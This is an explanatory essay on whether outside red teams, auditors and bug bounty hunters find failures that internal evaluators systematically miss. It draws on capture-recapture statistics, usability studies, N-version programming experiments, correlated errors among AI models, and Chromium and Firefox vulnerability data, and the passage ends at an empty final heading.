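# Do outside red teams find failures that internal evaluators systematically miss?

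## What counts as a systematic miss

Organisations that make software, machines or AI models test them before release, and most keep testing afterwards. Their own staff do much of this work by reading the code, running planned trials and reviewing user complaints. Many organisations also let outsiders test, sometimes because a regulator or customer insists and sometimes because they expect outsiders to notice what staff do not. Outside testing is long established in accounting, factory inspection and computer security, and AI developers have adopted it. People usually defend it by saying that outsiders find failures that insiders miss. This is trivially true, since no team finds everything. It is harder to establish whether outsiders find different kinds of failure or simply more failures, and, if the kinds differ, why.

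### Ways of testing, and who does it

Internal testing is anything the maker's staff do to find faults, from reading code line by line to asking an AI model thousands of set questions.

A red team looks for failures by acting as an adversary or a difficult user would. The idea comes from military planning, and WTOP (2026) reports that the US military helped popularise it during the Cold War by setting enemy teams against its own strategies and defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. In AI, the term has a broader meaning. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives four purposes for bringing in outsiders: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and get an independent assessment.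 A company with enough staff who have the right knowledge could in principle do all of these internally except the independent assessment.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a check-up at the doctor's. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Google alone paid $12 million in bounties in a year, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), an MIT researcher's talk on AI testing.

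Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Outsider Oversight* that an auditor checks the behaviour of a product or an organisation against stated standards and claims, and may never ask what else could go wrong. If the standards omit some kind of failure, even a scrupulous and independent auditor can miss it.

People in the field also classify testers by their relationship to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, has the clearest version. First-party evaluation is done by the developer itself, second-party evaluation by a contractor of the developer, such as a consulting firm, and third-party evaluation by someone with no contract with the developer. An insider, then, is a person or team on the payroll of the organisation that makes or runs the product. Anyone else who tests it is an outsider, including a paid contractor.

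Some researchers draw these lines differently. Raji and colleagues follow an older auditing convention, under which a customer who checks a supplier is a second party and a third party may be someone the company itself engaged. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, treat the distinction as a spectrum with grey areas throughout. The UK AI Security Institute falls in one of these grey areas. It is a government body, but Longpre counts it as a second party, alongside OpenAI's own network of outside red-teamers.

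A tester's label also doesn't show how much freedom the tester has. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. The evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. In a 2025 joint exercise among government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no documentation of Kenya running the models. Testers in that position can contribute new ideas to an evaluation without controlling how those ideas are used.

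Internal and outside testers are also hard to compare because they usually differ in access, meaning what they may see and use, as well as in who employs them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements about its own system rest on inside knowledge but lack credibility, whereas third parties may be credible but often see too little. Most third-party evaluators of AI have black-box access, which means they send queries to a model and read its answers. White-box access also covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its internal workings.

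### Three ways to miss a failure

When an outsider reports a failure that the maker never announced, any of three things may have happened inside.

An evaluation may miss a failure because nobody looked for it. NIST regularly tests commercial face recognition products, but before 2019 it did not measure how their accuracy varied between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST therefore overlooked for years that the products could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. It began to measure this after *Gender Shades*, an audit by the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League. NIST did not make the products, so the case also shows that an official outside tester can fail to look for a problem.

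Internal staff may have looked for a failure and not found it. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which the average software inspection found 57% of the defects in code and design documents. The inspectors missed the rest even though they had the right documents and were looking for defects.

Staff may also have found a failure but not reported it, or reported it to managers who did not act. Raji and colleagues cite press reports that Facebook suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation campaigns. An outsider who later publishes such a problem is telling the public about something the company already knew.

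An outsider's report looks much the same whether the company never looked for the failure, looked but missed it, or found it but a manager held the finding back. Test plans, logs and internal tickets can distinguish these cases, but outsiders seldom see those records. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company that never looked needs a wider test plan, and one that looked but missed the failure needs more skill or more hours. Neither remedy helps in the third case.

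A miss is systematic when insiders keep failing to find, report or act on a whole failure class, beyond what chance and limited effort would explain. A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause or a form, such as one type of coding error or bias against one group of people. One overlooked bug is not a systematic miss, and neither are forty scattered evenly over the product.

Insiders and outsiders may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because a policy can be implicit, an outsider may report a flaw that staff regard as intended behaviour. The two sides then disagree about the policy rather than differ in their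 ability to find failures.

### Why a new finding proves little

If a product has 100 failures, an inside team and an outside team that are equally able and work independently might each find any given failure with probability 0.6, which is close to the average for software inspections. On average, the insiders would find 60 failures and miss 40. The outsiders would also find 60, of which 36 would be failures the insiders had already found and 24 (0.6 × 40) would be new. So 40% of the outsiders' findings would be new to the maker, even though the outsiders have no special skill, better motives or different view of the product. A second team of employees would do just as well. Real teams are never quite so alike, but outsiders would have to find more new failures than this baseline to show that they have an advantage over a second inside team.

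Now suppose that 70 of the failures are ordinary coding errors (class A) and the other 30 appear only in languages the staff do not speak well (class B). Insiders find a coding error with probability 0.8 and a language failure with probability 0.1. For outsiders, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The example is plausible, since Longpre estimates that AI systems reach about a billion people in tens of languages and doubts that internal teams have a fluent speaker of each.

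The insiders find 56 coding errors and 3 language failures, 59 in all. The outsiders find 35 and 18, 53 in all. About 23 of the outsiders' findings are new, 7 of them coding errors and 16 language failures. That is 44% of what they found, close to the 40% that two identical teams produced, so the share of new findings barely distinguishes the two situations. The make-up of the new findings does, because about 70% are now language failures, against the 30% expected if both teams found every failure equally easily.

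Most of that tilt toward language failures comes from the insiders' weakness, not from any special skill among the outsiders. When the insiders stop, 14 coding errors and 27 language failures remain. If an outside team had a 0.6 chance of finding each failure, whatever its class, two-thirds of its new findings would still be language failures. A second team with the insiders' strengths and weaknesses would find about 14 new failures, fewer than 3 of them in language. A good comparison therefore needs both sides' findings sorted by class, and ideally a second inside team as a control.

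Even then, we can't infer the cause from the figure of 0.1 alone. The insiders may have spent an afternoon testing foreign languages and a month testing code. If another month on languages would close the gap, the miss is due to limited effort and is not systematic.

### Estimating what neither team found

In the first example, 16 of the 100 failures escape both teams. An organisation in real life does not know the total, but the overlap between the two lists gives a way to estimate it. The method comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, catch some number n1, mark them and put them back. Later catch n2 fish and count the number m that carry a mark. If marked fish make up the same share of the second catch as of the whole lake, then m / n2 = n1 / N, and so

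N = n1 × n2 / m.

Software engineers use the same formula, which they call a capture-recapture estimate, with inspectors in place of catches and defects in place of fish. In the first example it gives the correct total, 60 × 60 / 36 = 100.

The main assumption in El-Emam and Laitenberger's derivation of the formula is that whether one team finds a failure doesn't affect the other team's chance of finding it. The failures fall into four groups: 36 that both teams found, 24 that only the insiders found, 24 that only the outsiders found, and an unknown number that neither found. Under that assumption, the number both found times the number neither found equals the product of the other two numbers, so the unknown number is 24 × 24 / 36 = 16.

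Differences in skill between the teams don't bias the estimate, but it will be too low if some failures are harder to find than others and the same ones are hard for both teams. If p and q are the probabilities that the two teams find a given failure, the estimate is approximately the true N × average(p) × average(q) / average(pq). When p and q tend to be high for the same failures, average(pq) is larger than average(p) × average(q), which pushes the estimate below N.

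Suppose that the outsiders share the insiders' weakness, so both teams find each coding error with probability 0.8 and each language failure with probability 0.1. Each team finds 59 failures, and about 45 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 59 × 59 / 45.1, or about 77. The teams have found 73 between them, so the organisation would conclude that about 4 remain. In fact 27 remain, and 24 of those are language failures. Language failures are a shared blind spot here, meaning a class of failure that several teams miss because they hold the same assumption. The large overlap looks reassuring, but it results from the teams' shared weakness.

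| Two teams, 100 failures | New findings by outsiders | Class B among the new | Estimated total | Estimated as missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on every failure | 24 of 60 | 30% | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Different strengths | 23 of 53 | 70% | 105 | 23 | 18 |
| Same weakness in class B | 14 of 59 | 19% | 77 | 4 | 27 |

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) applied the whole family of estimators to data from real inspections of requirements documents and compared the results with the known number of defects. Here too the estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. This is a problem for comparing one inside team with one outside team, which gives only two sets of findings. Estimates are even less reliable when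 the overlap is small. In an example from *The Undiscovered*, Geer's 2015 column on measuring computer security, two catches of 41 and 62 frogs have 6 frogs in common. The plain formula gives a population of about 424, while a version that corrects for small samples gives 377.

Geer proposed applying the method to security flaws, with three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. The column also repeats advice from earlier work at Bell Labs to sort the faults into groups that are about equally easy to find and make a separate estimate for each group. If the teams' results matched the averages, this would correct the estimate in the example of the shared blind spot. In practice, each group must include some faults that more than one tester found. Two teams that each have a one-in-ten chance of finding any given language failure will have none of the thirty in common about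 three times in four, and the formula then divides by zero. Someone must also have thought of language as a category, which people with a shared blind spot have not done.

### Four explanations

If insiders do systematically miss some class of failure, there are four possible explanations. The first is incentives. Staff work for an employer that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The second is diversity, since outsiders may bring languages, professions and experiences that the staff lack. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends red-teaming by the general public partly because ordinary people may run into cultural and linguistic failures that experts do not anticipate. The third is access, but insiders usually have more of it, so it more often explains what outsiders miss. The fourth is shared assumptions.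 Colleagues absorb beliefs from each other about what could go wrong, and outsiders with the same training may hold those beliefs too.

Hiring an outside tester usually changes several factors at once. A foreign security firm on a short contract differs from internal staff in its pay, its people and its view of the system, and a count of its findings alone cannot separate the effects of these differences.

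### What the records leave out

Most of the evidence comes from records that people kept for other purposes, mainly to get problems fixed. These records distort the comparison between outside red teams and internal evaluators in several ways, many of which make the red teams look better than they are.

Bounty programmes commonly pay for the first report of a flaw and close later ones as duplicates. An independent second report is a rediscovery, and m in the formula is the number of rediscoveries. If the maker in the two-class example discards these reports, its log will show only the outsiders' 23 new findings and omit the 30 that confirmed the insiders' work.

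The order of testing has a similar effect. Outsiders often arrive after insiders have fixed the failures they found. With two equal teams, the outsiders would then find 24 of the 40 remaining failures, all of them new. The insiders would appear to have missed everything the outsiders can find, and with no overlap there would be no basis for an estimate.

Hardly anyone records how much effort goes into a search. If the outside team in the first example works for two such stretches instead of one, its chance of finding a given failure rises from 0.6 to 0.84 (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and it finds about 34 new failures instead of 24. A bounty open to thousands of people amounts to many such stretches, and no one knows how many hours went into searches that found nothing.

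A programme's rules on what it accepts also affect which failures get recorded. Longpre and Appel note that AI developers often restrict their bounties to security flaws. In a survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme defines four categories of attack through prompts but accepts reports on only three. If a bounty covers only security flaws, a lack of reports about, say, bad medical advice reflects that rule and is weak evidence of what outsiders can find.

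Many findings are never recorded. Longpre and colleagues report that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep it to themselves, email a single company or post it on social media. The researchers also saw little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Flaws that staff find and quietly fix before release are at least as hard to see from outside.

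The surviving reports are not independent draws from a fixed set of failures. Ozment, in a dissertation on eight years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system, warns that researchers who model the discovery of security flaws often assume independence without checking it. Publishing one flaw can prompt other people to look for similar ones. The product also changes over time, so early and late testers face different sets of failures. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a bug report shows only that somebody filed it, not how many users ran into the defect. Even web browsers' public bug trackers, which list reports from staff and outsiders together, have some of these problems.

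## How much any second team would find

Professional testers doing the same job on the same product disagree far more than the two equally able teams in the earlier example, which raises the baseline an outside team has to beat.

### Seventeen teams and one hotel website

Usability testers look for places where people get stuck or confused using a product. Rolf Molich, a usability consultant, has compared their work in a series of studies called Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE). Several professionals or teams separately evaluate the same website, and comparing their reports shows how much they agree.

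In CUE-2, nine organisations evaluated Microsoft's email service Hotmail. They reported 310 different problems, of which 232 (75%) appeared in only one report. Two problems appeared in six or more reports. If each organisation had found 60% of the problems independently of the others, fewer than 1% would have appeared in only one report.

In CUE-4, 17 experienced teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York and reported 340 different issues. Only nine issues appeared in more than half of the reports. Another 205 (60%) came from a single team each, including 61 that the study classed as serious or critical.

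If the hotel had hired the seventeenth team after the other 16, that team would have reported, on average, about 12 new issues (205 / 17), 3 or 4 of them serious or critical. At Hotmail, the ninth organisation would have added about 26. These figures are averages over all the teams and don't depend on who employs them, but if the last team happened to be the only outside one, its report would look like proof that insiders can't see serious problems.

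The 75% and 60% are shares of the combined list of problems. The share within a typical team's report is lower, because problems that several teams noticed appear in several reports. The CUE-4 reports must have contained at least 538 entries (205 problems reported once, 126 at least twice and 9 at least nine times), so at most 38% of the entries were unique to one team. For CUE-2 the maximum is 59%. An entry counts as unique here only if no other team reported it, so many more would be new to a single inside team.

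The teams disagreed partly because they chose their own methods and spent very different amounts of effort. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 70% of the Hotmail findings were unique even within tasks that most or all of the teams used. In CUE-9, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of test sessions on a car rental company's website. They still found mostly different problems, more than 200 in all, and often disagreed about how serious a problem was.

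Usability is an imperfect test case because nobody has a list of the true problems. Some problems that only one team reported may be false alarms or matters of taste, and vague reports make it hard to tell whether two teams are describing the same problem.

### Reviewers looking for known flaws

Security flaws allow a firmer test because researchers can confirm them in advance. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read through the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The flaws were of three common types: cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser; cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request; and SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

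None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws. Experience did not reliably make a reviewer more accurate or more effective, so an organisation can't assume that a more senior second team would find what the first team missed. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A long list from an outside team may therefore partly reflect a greater willingness to report doubtful cases, so a fair comparison has to check whether both teams' findings are real.

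Instructions also affect what reviewers find. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. The effect of instructions complicates many comparisons between insiders and outsiders, because an outside red team is usually told to break in, while the staff who reviewed the same code may only have been checking that it worked. The outsiders could do much better because of their instructions alone.

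### Separate teams, same mistakes

People who work separately also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a method for making software safer. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In work published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that they do, as they recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

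Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs to one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and its answer consisted of 241 yes-or-no values. After a screening on 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million simulated inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

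The statistical test starts from each program's own failure rate. From these rates one can calculate Pm, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input if their failures are unrelated. It equals 1 minus the probability that no program fails, minus the probability that exactly one does. Over T inputs, independence then predicts T × Pm joint failures. If K is the number that actually occur,

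z = (K − T × Pm) / √(T × Pm × (1 − Pm))

gives the gap between the two in standard deviations. A value above about 2.6 rejects independence at the 99% level, and the 27 programs passed that mark.

When three programs voted, the majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been at most about 1.5 in a million (3 × 0.0007²). Voting was still much more reliable than using one program, but it reduced failures by a much smaller factor than it would have if the failures had been independent.

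Many of the students' faults looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that some special-case inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution, so programmers who made different logical errors still failed on the same inputs. Contact between the students cannot explain the correlated failures, because all of them involved programs from both universities. One student with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that correlated with those of a student at the other university who had none.

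Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed it on casual classroom programming, inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance testing.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for joint failures. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested for joint failures in 20 programs from four universities, using 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, but the size of the effect in other software is less certain.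 Knight and Leveson had written in 1986 that their result might not extend beyond the problem they chose.

The students were writing programs rather than testing them, but Knight and Leveson suspected that testers share programmers' weaknesses and are likely to overlook the same special cases when constructing test data. They cite an experiment with eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures.

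Shared blind spots are compatible with the disagreement among usability teams. Suppose two teams each find 10% of a product's problems. If their findings were independent, about 1% of the problems would appear on both lists. If 3% do, the overlap is three times what we would expect by chance, yet each team still misses 70% of what the other found.

### AI models as the second team

AI models now do much of the testing that a second human team would once have done, but a model from another company may not give a fully independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often make the same errors. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three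 wrong answers. Some of that gap is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. If that pattern holds for newer models, better testers will also be less independent.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

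Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and kept the 48 programs that passed the same kind of screening as in 1986. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher.

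Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents. Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million.

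Using a mix of models reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30%.

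In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used 24 combinations of model and supporting software to search for security flaws in a commercial-grade codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed flaws. The most productive combination found 60.4% of these over two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model.

They ran each combination twice. Between 35% and 83% of all the flaws found in the two runs appeared in both. If both runs found the same number of flaws, between about 9% and 48% of the second run's findings were new. At the top of that range, repeating a run with the same tester seems to produce as large a share of new findings as the average outsider might hope to.

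### What an inside-outside comparison has to show

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text that an AI model produced, containing 150 planted errors. In the control, the equivalent of adding a second inside team, two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One fresh review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%.

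The outsider's apparent advantage may have come from being a better reviewer rather than from having a different point of view, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the other company's model. The exact figures are provisional because the original model's reviews survive only as transcribed records, without its raw output.

The same design would work with people. Two inside teams, A and B, and an outside team, C, would test the same version of a product for the same number of hours with the same instructions. The findings B adds to A's list measure what any second team of employees would contribute. C has an advantage only if it adds more valid findings than B does, or finds a class of failure that both A and B miss. If A misses a class but B finds it, A's miss was due to bad luck or a weakness of that one team, and the organisation could have fixed it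 by assigning more staff.

One inside team and one outside team are too few for a comparison, because individual teams differ so much. In CUE-4, nine of the 17 teams watched people use the hotel's website, and the other eight relied on expert review. The issues that the two groups identified showed no practical difference. Yet anyone who compared just one team from each group would have found, on average, at least 24 discrepancies between their reports, and might easily have attributed them to the method. Before a gap between inside and outside teams can be attributed to that distinction, it has to be larger than the gaps between teams within each group.

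Even this design would not reveal kinds of failure that all three teams miss, unless somebody plants failures in the product beforehand, as Song did, or waits for failures to appear in use.

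## Bug reports from inside and outside at Chromium and Firefox

Web browsers allow something close to this comparison on a large scale, because staff and outsiders search the same code for years and their reports go into the same tracker. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) made the most direct large comparison of inside and outside findings in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They used tracker data from Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Google Chrome's code, for 2008 to 2022, and from Mozilla's Firefox for 2012 to 2022. They concluded that outsiders report different types of flaw from internal teams, and that bounties therefore complement the staff's expertise. The two sets of reports do differ, but expertise is only one of several possible reasons.

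### Sorting 31,000 reports

For Chromium, the researchers first sorted reports by the reporter's email address, counting those from Google addresses and from ClusterFuzz as internal. ClusterFuzz is Google's automated system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input until it crashes. This rule alone would have misclassified many reports, because Google often uses ClusterFuzz or a staff member's account to re-enter flaws that outsiders reported privately. In those cases the researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "credits to" or "congratulations" next to an outsider's name. They identified the real reporter for 98% of the valid external reports.

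For Firefox, the researchers relied mainly on the tags that Mozilla gives to outside reports and bounty claims. They also found around 650 reports that looked internal but came from outsiders. They could tell internal and outside reports apart in 97% of cases.

A few people have belonged to both groups. The researchers counted one reporter as external who had served on Chrome's security team from 2008 to 2013 and later earned bounties as an outsider. Such reporters have an insider's training, so the two groups differ less in background than their labels imply.

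| | Chromium, internal | Chromium, external | Firefox, internal | Firefox, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 13,137 | 12,221 | 4,229 | 1,837 |
| Share about stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |
| Most common weakness | Memory buffer error | Expired pointer | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error |
| Most common weakness, stable releases only | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error |
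| Most common component | Blink | Blink | JavaScript compiler | Core web-page code |

Ordinary users run stable releases, while testers and bug hunters are the main users of development releases. In a memory buffer error, a program reads or writes outside the block of memory meant for a piece of data. In an expired pointer error, it uses memory it has already freed. Blink is the part of Chromium that turns a web page's code into what the user sees.

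Atefi and colleagues also report that outsiders were better represented among critical flaws in both browsers. The gap in Firefox must have been tiny, since 25.8% of external reports and 25.8% of all reports with a severity rating were rated critical.

### Significant differences and large ones

The researchers used Pearson's chi-squared test to check whether the two groups' reports differed by more than chance. For each category, such as one type of weakness, the test calculates the number of reports E that each group would have filed if both had the same mix. It then compares E with the actual number O:

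χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The larger the sum, the harder it is to attribute the differences to chance. In both browsers, the groups differed in release channel, severity, component, weakness type and programming language, all with p-values below 0.001.

These p-values are weak evidence of how large the differences are. If the number of reports doubles and the percentages stay the same, χ² doubles. With 25,358 reports, the p-value would fall below 0.001 even if a type of flaw made up 30% of one group's reports and 32% of the other's. The test also treats every report as an independent event, although one person or one fuzzer may report dozens of similar flaws, and the totals include duplicate reports of the same flaw.

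The gap in release channel between insiders and outsiders is large, at 29 percentage points in Chromium and 12 in Firefox, and runs in the same direction in both browsers. The evidence on weakness types is less consistent. The most common type differed between the groups only in Chromium, and that difference disappeared within stable releases. Where each group searched therefore explains some of the apparent difference in the kinds of bugs they found, but not all of it, because the groups still differed significantly in severity, weakness type, component and language within stable releases.

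Outsiders focus on stable releases. In Chromium, 1,297 of them reported flaws in stable releases and 198 in development releases. By the time a version is stable, staff and their tools have had weeks to search it, so outsiders are mostly looking for flaws that insiders missed. Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes should encourage more outsiders to test development releases. This would get flaws fixed earlier and make the two groups easier to compare.

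ClusterFuzz also makes the comparison between insiders and outsiders partly a comparison between machines and people. Fuzzers are good at provoking crashes, and memory errors often cause crashes, so we would expect an automated system to report many memory errors. Memory buffer errors made up 32.5% of internal Chromium reports. To separate the effect of automation from the effect of being an insider, we would need to compare what staff and outsiders each find by reading code, but the published figures don't allow that.

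The effort each group put into searching probably also varied. Outsiders filed 39% of Chromium's reports in 2019 and 60% in 2021, as internal reports fell from 1,908 to 1,130 and external ones rose from 1,241 to 1,665. Neither group's abilities are likely to have changed enough in two years to explain that shift.

Payment rules also give outsiders a reason to search where insiders don't. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) introduced a four-day grace period after each code change. If someone inside the project found a new flaw within those four days, an outsider who reported it got nothing. The current rules, in Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, go further and generally exclude any Firefox flaw that staff have already reported. Mozilla sensibly wants to pay for flaws that it could not have detected and fixed without the outsider, but these rules mean that outsiders might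 report different flaws from insiders even if both groups had exactly the same skills.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers first studied rediscovery because of a dispute over whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that it may not be, since a patch can alert attackers to a flaw they would otherwise never have found. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in 2014, suggesting that when one person finds a flaw, someone else has probably found it recently or will find it soon.

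Early estimates of the rediscovery rate came from small samples. Ozment found 14 rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.69% of those listed. Finifter and colleagues (2013) put the average rate at 4.6% for Chromium and found a similar rate for Firefox. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work.

Atefi and colleagues had far more data, with 3,905 duplicate reports for Chromium and 1,262 for Firefox. They traced each duplicate to the original report and kept only the earliest report when the same person had reported a flaw several times. In Chromium, 8.63% of the flaws in stable releases and 4.26% of those in development releases were independently rediscovered by at least one other person. The rates for Firefox were 9.27% and 12.37%.

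Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in Chromium's stable releases are harder to find than those in development releases, despite the higher rate for stable releases. Presumably, testing during development removes the easy ones. More than six times as many outsiders reported flaws in stable releases, and developers took 81 days on average to fix a flaw there, compared with 12 days in a development release. The rate was only twice as high, even though many more people had much more time to find each flaw.

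They did not publish how many flaws insiders and outsiders both found, which is m in the capture-recapture formula. The rediscovery rate only shows that at most about 9% of the flaws in stable Chromium releases can appear on both groups' lists. The true share is probably lower, because two outsiders can also find the same flaw. The share was 43% for the two equal teams in the earlier example.

The small overlap is weak evidence that the groups find different things. Developers fixed a fifth of all flaws within five days of the first report, which left little time for anyone to find them again. Staff who can look up an existing report also have little reason to file another.

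The timing of rediscoveries shows that flaws vary greatly in how hard they are to find. A second report was most likely in the first few days after the first, and the chance then fell quickly, even among flaws that developers had not yet fixed. Atefi and colleagues infer that only a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. These differences would push a capture-recapture estimate down, while early fixes would push it up, and the two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

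### What attackers used

Reports matter most when they concern flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Using a US government catalogue and comments in the bug trackers, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 88.9% of exploited flaws did, compared with 57.5% of outsiders' reports. Exploited flaws were also more severe. In Chromium, 71.4% were rated high, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were rated critical, compared with 25.8%.

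The researchers concluded that bounty programmes should steer outsiders toward the flaws that attackers prefer. The difference in release channel is unsurprising, though, because attackers gain little from breaking a version that almost nobody uses. The difference in severity may be partly circular in Firefox. Mozilla reserves the critical rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Critical Firefox reports in the study's data fell from 391 in 2012 to none in 2021, so Mozilla probably did not apply the rating this way throughout the period.

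The sample is too small to show firmly whether outsiders look for the kinds of coding error that attackers exploit. Memory buffer errors were the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers, and they were also very common in outsiders' reports. The researchers found no significant difference in weakness type between exploited flaws and all other flaws, but they did find differences in the components affected. Attackers most often used flaws in XPConnect, a part of Firefox that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code, and outsiders seldom reported flaws there.

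### How testers and hackers search

The trackers record what people found but not how they looked for it. In *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, both internal testers and outside hackers. The two groups described similar steps. They gather information about a program, work out how it behaves, identify where an attacker could reach it, test those places, and judge whether the result is a security flaw.

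Votipka and colleagues attributed the groups' different results mainly to experience. Hackers tend to work on many programs and so see many kinds of flaw, while testers mostly see flaws in their employer's products. This supports the idea that outsiders contribute diversity, but it also implies that an organisation could close part of the gap by training its staff. Knowledge of the underlying system matters too, since someone who knows how an operating system manages memory can recognise that a crash is dangerous when another tester would dismiss it as harmless.

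Testers can read the design documents and ask developers how a feature should work, while hackers often have to work this out from the program's behaviour. That takes time, but it can also help, because someone who hasn't been told how a feature should work is less likely to assume it works that way. Testers also usually have to check both that a product works and that it is safe, whereas hackers can choose their targets for money or out of interest.

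The interviews help explain the difference in the browsers' reports, but they can't show how much each factor contributed, because people can describe their habits without knowing how many flaws those habits led them to. Chromium and Firefox are open source, so lack of access to the code can't explain any difference between the flaws that outsiders and staff find. Staff still have the advantage of colleagues to ask, unpublished bug reports and large fuzzing systems.

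### AI models on both sides

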